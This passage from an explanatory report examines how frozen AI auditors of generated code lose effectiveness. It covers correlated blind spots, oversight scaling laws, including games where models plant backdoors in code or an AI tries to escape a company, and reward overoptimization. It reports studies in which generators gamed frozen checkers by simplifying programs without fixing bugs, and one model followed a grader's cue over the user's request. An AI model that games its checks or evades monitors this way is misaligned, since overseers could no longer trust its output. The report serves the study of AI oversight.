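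Using different coding agents did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues' failing programs formed 158 pairs from different agents, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still helped because many of the other programs were flawless. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, while a vote among three programs failed on an average of 131.

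These were all programs, but an auditor checking one has to do some of the same reasoning. If it also wrongly requires the circle to pass through all three points, it will approve the faulty code. An ambiguous specification can also lead the generator and the auditor to the same error. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared readings of ambiguous specifications among the causes of Knight and Leveson's result. Using an auditor from another company won't remove that cause, because it works from the same specification.

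### How often generator and auditor fail together

A short formula shows how much shared mistakes matter. Let *p* be the share of tasks on which the generator writes faulty code, and *q* the share on which the auditor would fail to recognise a fault. Let *r* be the correlation between these two failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen on the same tasks. The share of tasks on which both fail is

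*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The term *pq* is the value if mistakes were independent, and the rest is what shared mistakes add. The formula is a rearrangement of the standard definition of correlation for yes-or-no events.

If the generator and the auditor each fail on 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of tasks. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. In 1,000 tasks, the generator writes 100 faulty programs in either case, and the auditor misses 10 of them if the failures are independent and 55 if they are correlated.

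| Correlation | Both fail | Share of the generator's faults that the auditor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

This can make an auditor look far better in testing than it is in use. If a company plants artificial faults evenly across all kinds of task, the auditor in this example will catch 90% of them, whatever the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, it will catch only 45% of the faults that the company's own generator makes.

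A smaller correlation can be just as harmful when the generator rarely fails. If the generator fails on 1% of tasks and the auditor on 10%, a correlation of 0.3 between their failures is enough for the auditor to miss almost every fault, because almost all of the generator's failures are on tasks where the auditor also fails.

Two different causes can produce the correlation. Some tasks are so hard that almost anyone is likely to fail on them. The two models may also have learned the same mistake, perhaps from the same training text. Replacing the auditor with an equally capable model from elsewhere can help with learned mistakes but does little about hard tasks.

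### Whether AI models make similar mistakes

Two papers from 2025 measured how similar AI models' mistakes are, mainly on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models. On one public leaderboard with 71 of them, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

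Kim and colleagues also had some of the models judge the others without an answer key. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one, so the judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. An auditor fails in the same way when it approves a mistake because it would have made the same one.

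Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first had to separate similarity from accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. A simple measure of similarity is the amount by which they exceed chance, divided by the most they could exceed it:

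(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, the score is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. This is the same case as the generator and auditor with a correlation of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues adjusted for differences in accuracy and still found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. They also compared 130 models, each only with models from other developers, and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, using an auditor from another developer will give less protection than it used to.

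None of this gives a value of *r* for code. The rate at which models agree on a wrong answer differs from the chance that an auditor misses a fault, and a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong together, so forecasting is a poor guide to missed bugs.

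### Auditors from another vendor

At first sight, Dong's results support CrossAudit's rule that the auditor must come from another vendor. Haiku, an Anthropic model, wrote all the programs. Over eight readings, OpenAI's Terra caught more of the defects than either Anthropic model did:

| Auditor of Haiku's programs | Recall, one reading | Recall, eight readings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 10.7% | 30.0% |
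| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | about 15.5% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | about 0.6% | 3.6% |

However, the comparison doesn't isolate shared blind spots, because the auditors differed in several other ways. CrossAudit ran the Anthropic models at a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers, so Haiku's eight readings were nearly identical and the repeats added little. The route used to access Terra did not allow that setting, so its readings varied and kept finding new faults. After a single reading, Haiku had caught more of the faults in Haiku's code than Terra had.

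Another explanation for Sonnet's low recall is that it seldom grades a finding as a blocker. It also flagged far fewer correct programs than Terra, and Dong did not compare the auditors at the same false-positive rate. The models also differ in general ability, regardless of which company made them.

A fairer test would use generators and auditors from the same two vendors, all with the same settings and false-positive rate. If blind spots follow the vendor, each auditor should do relatively worse on code from its own vendor's generator. The experiment by Xiang and colleagues comes closest to this design. Of GPT-5.5's 33 failed programs, Claude repaired 26 and GPT-5.5 repaired 21. Of Claude's 10, each model repaired 3. Claude was therefore better than GPT-5.5 at repairing GPT-5.5's failures, but no better at repairing its own. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but chance could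 too, since Claude had only ten failures.

The Codex reviewer's lower recall on Codex's own code also suggests that a model may miss the same faults when reviewing code as when writing it, but the faults in that code could also have been harder to find.

A different vendor's model may be a good second auditor even if it isn't a better one on its own. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. In one set of reviews, Claude found 56 of the errors in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 found 64, but they had only 35 in common. The joint-miss formula also applies to two auditors. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have escaped both, but 65 did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

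One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, against 64 for two reviews by Claude. This was the best pairing Song tried, and Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output. More importantly, on the 29 pieces of work where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. The benefit may therefore have come largely from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer, and only partly from using two different models.

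The reviewers from other vendors also had their own kind of false alarm, sometimes reporting that a tool or feature Claude had used did not exist, apparently because it was missing from their training.

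## What happens as the generator becomes more capable than the auditor

The capability gap between a generator and a frozen auditor is the difference in their ability on a given task. It partly determines how much recall the auditor loses as the generator improves.

### A gap on the task and a gap in general ability

The capability gap between a generator and an auditor depends on the task. A new generator may be far better than an old auditor at proving theorems, translating Finnish and designing databases, but that makes no difference if the auditor only has to say whether a short command deletes files outside the project folder. Both models will probably answer correctly nearly every time, so the gap is close to zero. They may be far apart at judging whether a new encryption routine is sound.

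General rankings are therefore only a rough guide to auditing ability. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked much higher at exposing faults than at solving problems. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch when models advised each other. Each of its 13 models tried to solve problems in mathematics, programming, linguistics and visual reasoning, and after every failed attempt an adviser model explained what had gone wrong. In comparisons of two advisers helping the same model, the one worse at solving the problems gave the more useful advice in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on the subject.

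Solving ability predicted advising ability best on programming problems, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (0 would mean no relation and 1 identical rankings). The advisers also had an easier job than an auditor, because an ordinary program had already established that the attempt was wrong and, for code, gave them the number of tests passed.

### Oversight as a contest between rated players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on the relation between general ability and oversight. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it, and they rate both players as chess federations rate theirs. If the auditor has the rating *A* and the generator the rating *G*, the auditor's chance of winning is

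1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*G* − *A*)/400</sup>)

Only the difference between the ratings matters. The number 400 is a convention from chess, and it means that a player rated 400 points higher wins ten games for every one it loses.

These are ratings for one particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used a separate rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected the game rating to depend on general ability in three phases. A model below some threshold *g*<sub>1</sub> can't really play, and small improvements don't help it. Above the threshold, the game rating *E* rises in a straight line with general ability *g*:

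*E* = *E*<sub>1</sub> + *α*(*g* − *g*<sub>1</sub>)

*E*<sub>1</sub> is the rating of a model that can't yet play, and the slope *α* is the number of game points gained per point of general ability. The rating stops rising at a second threshold, where the model plays as well as anyone can. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are. A simple counting game with a known perfect strategy produced roughly these three phases.

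The researchers then had models of different strengths play four games that resemble oversight. In Mafia, a group has to identify the one member secretly working against it. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite sides of a question and picks a winner. In Backdoor Code, one model adds a hidden fault to a working program and the other decides whether the program contains one. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI system tries to escape from a company, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

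| Game | Rating of the overseen model as general ability grows | Rating of the overseer as general ability grows | Estimated success of oversight at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Nearly flat | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

The percentages are estimates for a 400-point gap, extrapolated from fitted lines well beyond the data. The general ratings of the models in the study ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. The figure for Debate is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time.

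The estimates also allow oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues used whichever number of steps gave the best result. A frozen auditor has to cover the whole gap in one step, so by the same fitted lines it can't do better than these figures and may do worse.

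### The formula applied to a frozen auditor

Suppose a company freezes an auditor whose rating at finding hidden faults equals its generator's rating at hiding them, then upgrades the generator several times. When the generator is 200 points ahead, the auditor's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10<sup>200/400</sup>), or about 24%.

| Generator's lead in game rating | Auditor's chance of winning |
|---|---|
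| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

How quickly the generator moves down this table depends on its slope. With a slope of 1, a generator that gains 400 points of general ability also gains 400 game points, and the auditor's chance drops to 9%. With a slope of 0.25, it gains only 100 game points, and the auditor's chance is still 36%. With a slope of 0, as in Debate, the chance stays at 50% no matter how capable the generator becomes.

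A fixed auditor's general ability doesn't change, so its slope (how much its oversight performance improves with general ability) has no effect. In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than the models they oversaw. This is encouraging for a company that upgrades both models, but a fixed auditor doesn't benefit.

An auditor can also start ahead of the generator. With a lead of 400 game points, it wins 91% of the time. Its chance of winning still falls with every generator upgrade unless the generator's rating levels off.

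Applying the formula to a deployed pair, such as Sonnet 5 auditing Sonnet 5.5, would require the slope and starting ratings for the auditing task, as well as both models' scores on a general index of ability. Engels and colleagues measured the slope and starting ratings only for models available in early 2025.

### What the formula assumes

The formula's most important assumption is that the generator is trying to beat the auditor. The researchers instructed the overseen models to do this, but a generator at work is usually just trying to finish a task, and it doesn't choose its honest mistakes to exploit the auditor's weaknesses. The formula therefore models deliberate concealment, the rarest of the four causes of bad code, and doesn't predict how many ordinary bugs an auditor will miss.

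The formula also leaves out false alarms. In Backdoor Code, an auditor that flagged every program would have won every game. The formula gives each player only one rating per role, so it can't represent an auditor that beats one generator but loses to another with the same rating because it shares the second generator's blind spots.

Even with a generator that is trying to win, the steep line for Backdoor Code is less alarming than it looks, because stronger models earned higher ratings by making fewer programming errors, not by hiding faults better. The generator had up to five attempts to produce an altered program that worked as intended, and stronger models succeeded more often. Once a program worked, the auditor was no more likely to miss the fault if a stronger model had written it. Even the strongest models won only about half of their games against the weakest auditors.

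This is some of the best evidence that a weaker auditor can oversee a more capable generator, but the test conditions were easy. The programs were solutions to contest problems, and Engels and colleagues note that the hidden faults were often obvious to people. Real software spreads over many files, so a capable generator has more opportunities to do something the auditor can't follow.

### Honest mistakes by stronger generators

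Mistakes can become harder to spot even if the generator isn't hiding them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers without an answer key. They measured how often each judge rejected wrong answers (its recall) and how often it accepted right ones.

Recall fell sharply as the generators improved. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison included only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the fall doesn't simply reflect the stronger model failing on harder problems. Both Qwen models come from the same company, so shared blind spots may explain part of this drop. But nearly all the judges showed the same pattern,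 including those from other companies.

Wrong answers from stronger models may have been harder to detect because their errors were less obvious. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, which a judge could notice without understanding the problem. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the answer looked sound.

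A lower recall does not necessarily mean that more mistakes get through, because a stronger generator also makes fewer of them. The share of answers that are wrong and still pass is the generator's error rate times the auditor's miss rate. Suppose the weaker generator is wrong on 40% of problems and the stronger one on 10%, and apply the two recalls above:

| Generator | Wrong before the audit | Recall | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers that pass |
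|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40% | 68% | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| Stronger | 10% | 17% | 1.7% | 8.3% |

The company is better off with the stronger generator, even though the auditor catches a much smaller share of its mistakes. But the auditor used to remove 27 mistakes in every 100 answers and now removes fewer than two, so the company depends almost entirely on the generator being right. If the stronger generator were wrong on more than about 15% of problems, more mistakes would get through than before.

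That could easily happen, because companies tend to give a better generator harder work. Harder problems also caused more false alarms in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected right answers when their own were wrong. On the hard problems, 39% of the false alarms involved this kind of mistake.

Replacing the judge with a stronger model helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and on hard problems in the other subjects, stronger judges did hardly any better. When strong generators wrote the answers, GPT-4o was not much more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. But none of the tasks involved code, and a code auditor that can run tests has evidence that these judges lacked.

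### Weaker models reviewing stronger models' code

Studies of code are more favourable to weak reviewers, but they mostly measure how much feedback and revision improve the code rather than how accurately reviewers judge it. In *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, a paper for a 2025 workshop on AI and code, Pan, Phang and colleagues reported that weaker models sometimes gave feedback as useful as that of stronger ones. Feedback followed by revision consistently improved results on two of their three sets of programming tasks. On the third, it mainly helped weaker generators, which suggests that a strong generator may have less to gain from a reviewer.

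*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) tested more directly where such improvements come from. In its main experiments, a stronger model reviewed a weaker one's work. The paper also reversed the roles, which matches the situation of a frozen auditor reviewing a more capable generator. The weaker model received the stronger one's answer and had to submit a corrected version.

| Generator and weaker reviewer | Task | Right before review | Right after review |
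|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, reviewed by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Programming | 59.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, reviewed by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Science questions | 77.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reviewed by GPT-4o mini | Programming | 43.7% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reviewed by GPT-4o mini | Science questions | 89.9% | 57.6% |

The weaker reviewers improved the code in both pairs. To test whether the reviewers had found faults in the code, Ning and colleagues replaced the stronger model's program with an empty placeholder and kept the instruction to correct it. Flash Lite then solved 61.4% of the problems, more than GPT-5 mini had solved alone. Most of the first pair's improvement may therefore come from the form of the request, which seems to encourage a model to submit a complete program that handles its input and output properly.

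The second pair is better evidence that a weak reviewer can help. GPT-4o mini solved only 26.5% of the problems when it started from the placeholder, but 51.6% when it started from Gemini's program, so it clearly relied on that program. It also improved on it, though some of its corrections may have been simple repairs to input and output.

Gemini answered 178 of the 198 science questions correctly, but only 114 answers were right after GPT-4o mini's review, so GPT-4o mini must have overturned at least 64 correct answers. If GPT-4o mini had instead been an auditor that could only allow or block answers, and had blocked every answer it disagreed with, its false-positive rate would have been at least 36%.

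### More time, better tools and narrower questions

Giving a frozen auditor more computing time can make it more effective without changing its weights. In tests by Shen and colleagues, raising the effort level from low to medium helped Claude Opus 5.5 a lot, but raising it further hardly helped.

Tools can help as well. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, solved 47% of 164 programming tasks on its own and 57% when it could see the results of running its program and then revise it. Some of this gain may come just from having another try. Cupiał and colleagues found that models solved 18 percentage points more of the programming problems after up to ten attempts, even without an adviser.

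Under the rating formula, any help that doubles the auditor's odds of winning (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) makes up for 400 × log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 120 points. If the generator gains 120 points on the task every year, one doubling offsets one year of gains. After that, the company has to double the odds again, and extra thinking time eventually stops helping.

A fixed auditor may stay reliable for longer on narrower questions, because they can reduce the generator's slope, meaning how much its advantage grows as it becomes more capable. For example, the auditor could check whether a script deletes anything outside a given folder, rather than whether it is safe, which could depend on almost anything the generator knows. The narrower question has a plain answer, and if the script is short, a much more capable generator gains little advantage.

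Trębacz and colleagues give a similar reason for separating the auditor from the generator in Codex. The generator has to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a security boundary as another obstacle. The auditor only has to decide whether an action may cross that boundary, and OpenAI can test and improve this decision separately.

An auditor that checks only whether a script deletes files outside its folder can approve one that charges every customer the wrong price. Codex's auditor also has a limited scope, since it never sees what the generator does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues write that it shouldn't be relied on to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

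### Training the generator to write work that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train the generator to write work that is easier to check. Ordinary training may make its work harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and, later in training, largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

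More recent models' reasoning is not necessarily easier for weaker models to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often weaker models reached the right answer when given increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, the leading open models did relatively poorly on this measure.

The remedy that Kirchner and colleagues tried is a game in rounds between a large generator, the prover, and a small auditor, the verifier. They wanted the pair to meet two conditions as nearly as possible:

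- **Completeness.** The generator solves the problem correctly, and the auditor accepts the solution.
- **Soundness.** The auditor rejects every wrong solution, even from a generator of the same kind that is trying to have it accepted.

Each round began with training the auditor to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The generator was then trained in two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the auditor with correct solutions in the helpful role, and with incorrect solutions in the other. The auditor in the next round was trained on both kinds of solution.

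Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions and were right much more often. But the model was less accurate than one trained only for right answers, a loss called the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as about 60% and 80%.

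The game worked when training the auditor took between about a sixtieth and a thousandth as much computation as training the generator. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak generator whose solutions were hard to follow. An auditor the same size as the generator also did poorly, because it didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a generator can predict the mistakes of an auditor very like itself, though they couldn't rule out that different training settings would have helped.

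These results apply only partly to a frozen auditor. The researchers retrained the auditor in every round, and training a generator against a fixed auditor creates other problems. The soundness condition also covers only generators of the same kind as the one in training, so a company that moves to a more capable kind has no assurance that the old auditor will reject the new generator's wrong solutions.

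Kim and Lee removed most of the accuracy loss by dividing the generator's work between two models. A solver learns only to find right answers. A translator then rewrites each solution, keeping the answer the same, so that a small auditor can check it. During training, the translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer look convincing.

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
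| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 7B, a small, old model. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge. They also note that the ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its model had no room to reason before writing its solution.

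The method is harder to apply to code. In a mathematics problem, the translator can rewrite the whole explanation as long as the final number stays the same, which is easy to check. In a program, the text that needs simplifying is also the text that runs. A company could run the translator's simpler program instead of the original, so that the auditor reads exactly what the computer executes. But the translation may introduce faults, and checking that two programs behave alike on every input can be as hard as auditing the original.

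## How a frozen auditor goes out of date

A frozen auditor can lose recall even if the generator becomes no more capable. One cause is drift, as programmers adopt new languages, libraries and styles and the auditor has to judge code unlike its training code. The other is optimisation pressure, which arises when developers use the auditor's verdicts to train or select a generator. The generator then comes to satisfy the auditor but may not do what its users want.

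### Drift

Suppose a company freezes its auditor in January, and its programmers switch to a new database tool in March. The tool has a command named "prune" that permanently deletes old tables. In the auditor's training data, commands with that name only clear out temporary files, so it allows this one. The programmers also start using a harmless command that was not in the training data, and the auditor blocks it. Drift can therefore cause both misses and false alarms. The reviewers in Song's experiment raised false alarms of this sort when they reported that real tools did not exist.

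The overall loss depends on how much of the traffic is new. If a share *s* of the harmful items is of an unfamiliar kind, then

recall = (1 − *s*) × recall on familiar items + *s* × recall on unfamiliar items

An auditor that catches 80% of familiar harmful items and 50% of unfamiliar ones has a recall of 71% once 30% of the harmful items are unfamiliar.

There is little direct evidence of how quickly frozen code auditors go out of date. Trębacz and colleagues found lower recall on Codex's own code, which suggests that recall depends on the kind of code and makes drift plausible. But they didn't follow one reviewer over time.

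A company can often correct for drift without changing the auditor's weights. In the example, adding a line to the rulebook explaining that "prune" permanently deletes tables would fix the problem, though the company still has to test the new rulebook. Drift also gives some warning. Nearly all ordinary traffic is sound, so if blocks jump after a new tool arrives, the extra blocks are probably false alarms, but there is no similar signal when the auditor misses more bad code.

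### Optimisation pressure

Researchers have studied optimisation pressure most closely in chat models. Developers often train these with a reward model, which scores answers roughly as people would. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens when a generator is increasingly optimised for high scores from a fixed reward model.

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion weights, in place of people. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. Each small model was a proxy, or imperfect substitute, for the large one, whose score counted as true quality.

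They then raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the generator writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the generator's weights don't change. In reinforcement learning, training changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the generator's output from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* sampling, it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With the distance *d* defined as the square root of the KL, true quality *R* followed these formulas:

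Best-of-*n* sampling: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Quality starts at 0 in both cases. The constant *α* describes how much quality rises at first, and *β* how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Under best-of-*n* sampling, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to 0 at *d* = *α*/*β*. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup>.

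The table shows an invented case of best-of-*n* sampling with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, in which the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of distance. The constant rate is an assumption based on Gao and colleagues' finding that proxy scores eventually rise roughly linearly.

| Distance *d* | Answers to choose from | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
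| 3 | about 22,000 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 4.8 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the proxy score would conclude that the answers were still improving at the bottom of the table. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-*n* sampling using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from chance. If the proxy score is true quality plus a random error, the answer with the highest score is probably good, but the error probably also raised its score. When quality and error vary equally, only half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. The error makes progress look faster than it is, but it can't by itself make the answers worse.

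Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may learn to score length highly. Optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where extra length helps. In code, an auditor might similarly learn to treat error handling as a sign of careful work. A generator trained on its verdicts could then add so much error handling that it hides real failures. The proxy score keeps rising because the process selects for it directly, and nothing in the process measures true quality.

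Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so a generator could optimise against them further before quality fell. The size of the generator mattered less. With a generator of 6 billion weights, quality peaked at almost the same distance as with one of 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy score and true quality was about the same. A more capable generator therefore doesn't necessarily exploit a fixed proxy faster. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warn that the formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

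*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula is also a good fit for some newer methods that train a generator directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

This can happen without any intent on the generator's part. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how behaviours spread during reinforcement learning. A behaviour's growth depends on how common it is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Suppose one program in 1,000 contains a habit that the auditor wrongly favours, and the habit's frequency relative to the alternatives grows by about 5% with each batch of training. If that rate stayed constant, the habit would appear in about 13% of programs after 100 batches and 96% after 200.

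The auditor would also block less code as the habit spread. Its records would look the same if the generator had become more careful, so a falling block rate is not good evidence of safety when the generator has trained on the auditor's verdicts.

### Experiments with frozen checkers

Researchers have since tested frozen checkers on several kinds of task. Only *RLAC* (2025) has results for code. Its critic looks at a program and proposes a test that the program is likely to fail, and a separate validator decides whether the program fails it. The generator earns a reward when its program passes. Li and colleagues studied a model that trains on its own answers to mathematics problems, without an answer key. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied a model that makes images from written descriptions and judges how well the images match the descriptions.

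| Study | Task | Frozen checker | Updated checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAC* | Code | Share of proposed tests that expose a real error falls from 42.3% to 33.9%; generator solves 92.1% of problems | Share stays above 39%; generator solves 93.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics | Error rate rises above 35%; generator's accuracy on a hard contest is 9.8% | Error rate falls close to zero; accuracy is 18.2% |
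| Chen and Pan | Images | Agreement with outside raters falls from 0.76 to 0.18 | Retrained on its own labels, agreement recovers less each time, with peaks falling from 0.50 to 0.19 |

The HumanEval benchmark has 164 problems, so the difference between 92.1% and 93.3% means the generator trained with the learning critic solved only two more than the one trained with the frozen critic. Before training, the model had solved 91.5%, one problem fewer than with the frozen critic.

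The fall in the frozen critic's detection rate is better evidence. It probably didn't happen just because the generator made fewer errors, since the learning critic's rate held up while its own generator improved more. The paper also reports that the frozen critic's tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and that the generator escaped them by simplifying its programs without fixing the bugs.

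The validator limited the harm a frozen critic could do, because a proposed test counted against a program only if the program failed it. *RLAC* also compares its method with one that lets a frozen reward model score programs directly. The reward-model method lowered the HumanEval score from 91.5% to 89.0%, but raised the score on MBPP, another set of programming problems, from 82.8% to 86.0%. The average over nine benchmark scores rose slightly for one starting model and fell by 1.7 points for another. These experiments show that a frozen checker becomes less useful on code, but they do not show that training against one reliably makes programs worse.

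The paper's experiment with short biographies shows more clearly how a generator can satisfy a checker without doing the task well. With a frozen critic, the model made far fewer false statements, but the number of correct facts per biography also fell, from 19.6 before training to about 17.8. With a learning critic, it rose to 21.6. A code generator could similarly leave out features in which an auditor might find a fault.

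In the mathematics study, Li and colleagues attribute the frozen verifier's rising error rate to a different problem, a capability gap that grew as the generator improved and the verifier stayed at the level of the original model. Their contest has only 30 problems, but each model attempted every problem 32 times, and freezing the verifier also lowered accuracy on four other benchmarks.

Chen and Pan's images show why ordinary spot checks may not reveal the decline. The images still looked normal, and the model didn't just repeat a few designs, but details no longer matched the descriptions. For example, a white truck became a van. In all five runs with a frozen judge, the judge's scores rose while the outside raters' scores fell. The outside raters were three AI models that score images, so their scores only approximate human judgement.

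The two studies differ on whether a checker can learn from its own model's labels. The mathematics verifier improved partly by training on answers that most of the model's attempts agreed on, while the image judge got worse when trained on its own verdicts. A likely reason is that widely agreed answers to mathematics problems are usually right, whereas the image judge's labels contained the mistakes that the generator had learned to exploit. A code auditor retrained on its own past verdicts would be closer to the image judge, because code whose flaws it had missed would be labeled as good.

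### Auditors that send no training signal

Those experiments all used the checker to train the generator. A deployed auditor may only allow or block actions, with no effect on the generator's weights. OpenAI deliberately separates the two jobs in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues explain that a training grader should catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate false alarms. It can also use extra information about what the task requires. The reviewer that customers use has to work with vague requests and avoid false alarms.

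Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard to please a grader may learn overly cautious or stylised habits that make later review worse. A reviewer that was also the grader would struggle to notice such habits. Codex separates the two only partially, because the reviewer and the generator share an underlying model. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, but says it has no clean way to measure this directly.

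An auditor exerts much less pressure on a generator that isn't trained on its verdicts. A generator that retries after every block still selects its output by those verdicts, as in best-of-*n* sampling. If the auditor allows a share *a* of attempts, retrying until it allows one moves the generator's output by a KL of log(1/*a*). For ordinary actions, an auditor might allow 99% of attempts, which gives a distance *d* of only about 0.1, compared with the distance of 2 at which quality peaked in the invented case above. The pressure is much greater on the rare actions that the auditor usually blocks, which is why Claude Code and Codex limit retries.

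The auditor's verdicts can also influence the generator's training or selection without anyone intending it. A company might train its next generator on records of sessions that went well, leaving out those with many blocks. Or it might compare several new generators and release the one that the auditor blocks least. Freezing the auditor's weights does not prevent this, so the company also needs rules about how it uses the audit records.

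Even with such rules, a generator might treat the auditor as another grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on beliefs about what its grader rewards, and counts a monitor in deployment as a grader. In one of the paper's selected examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray piece of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

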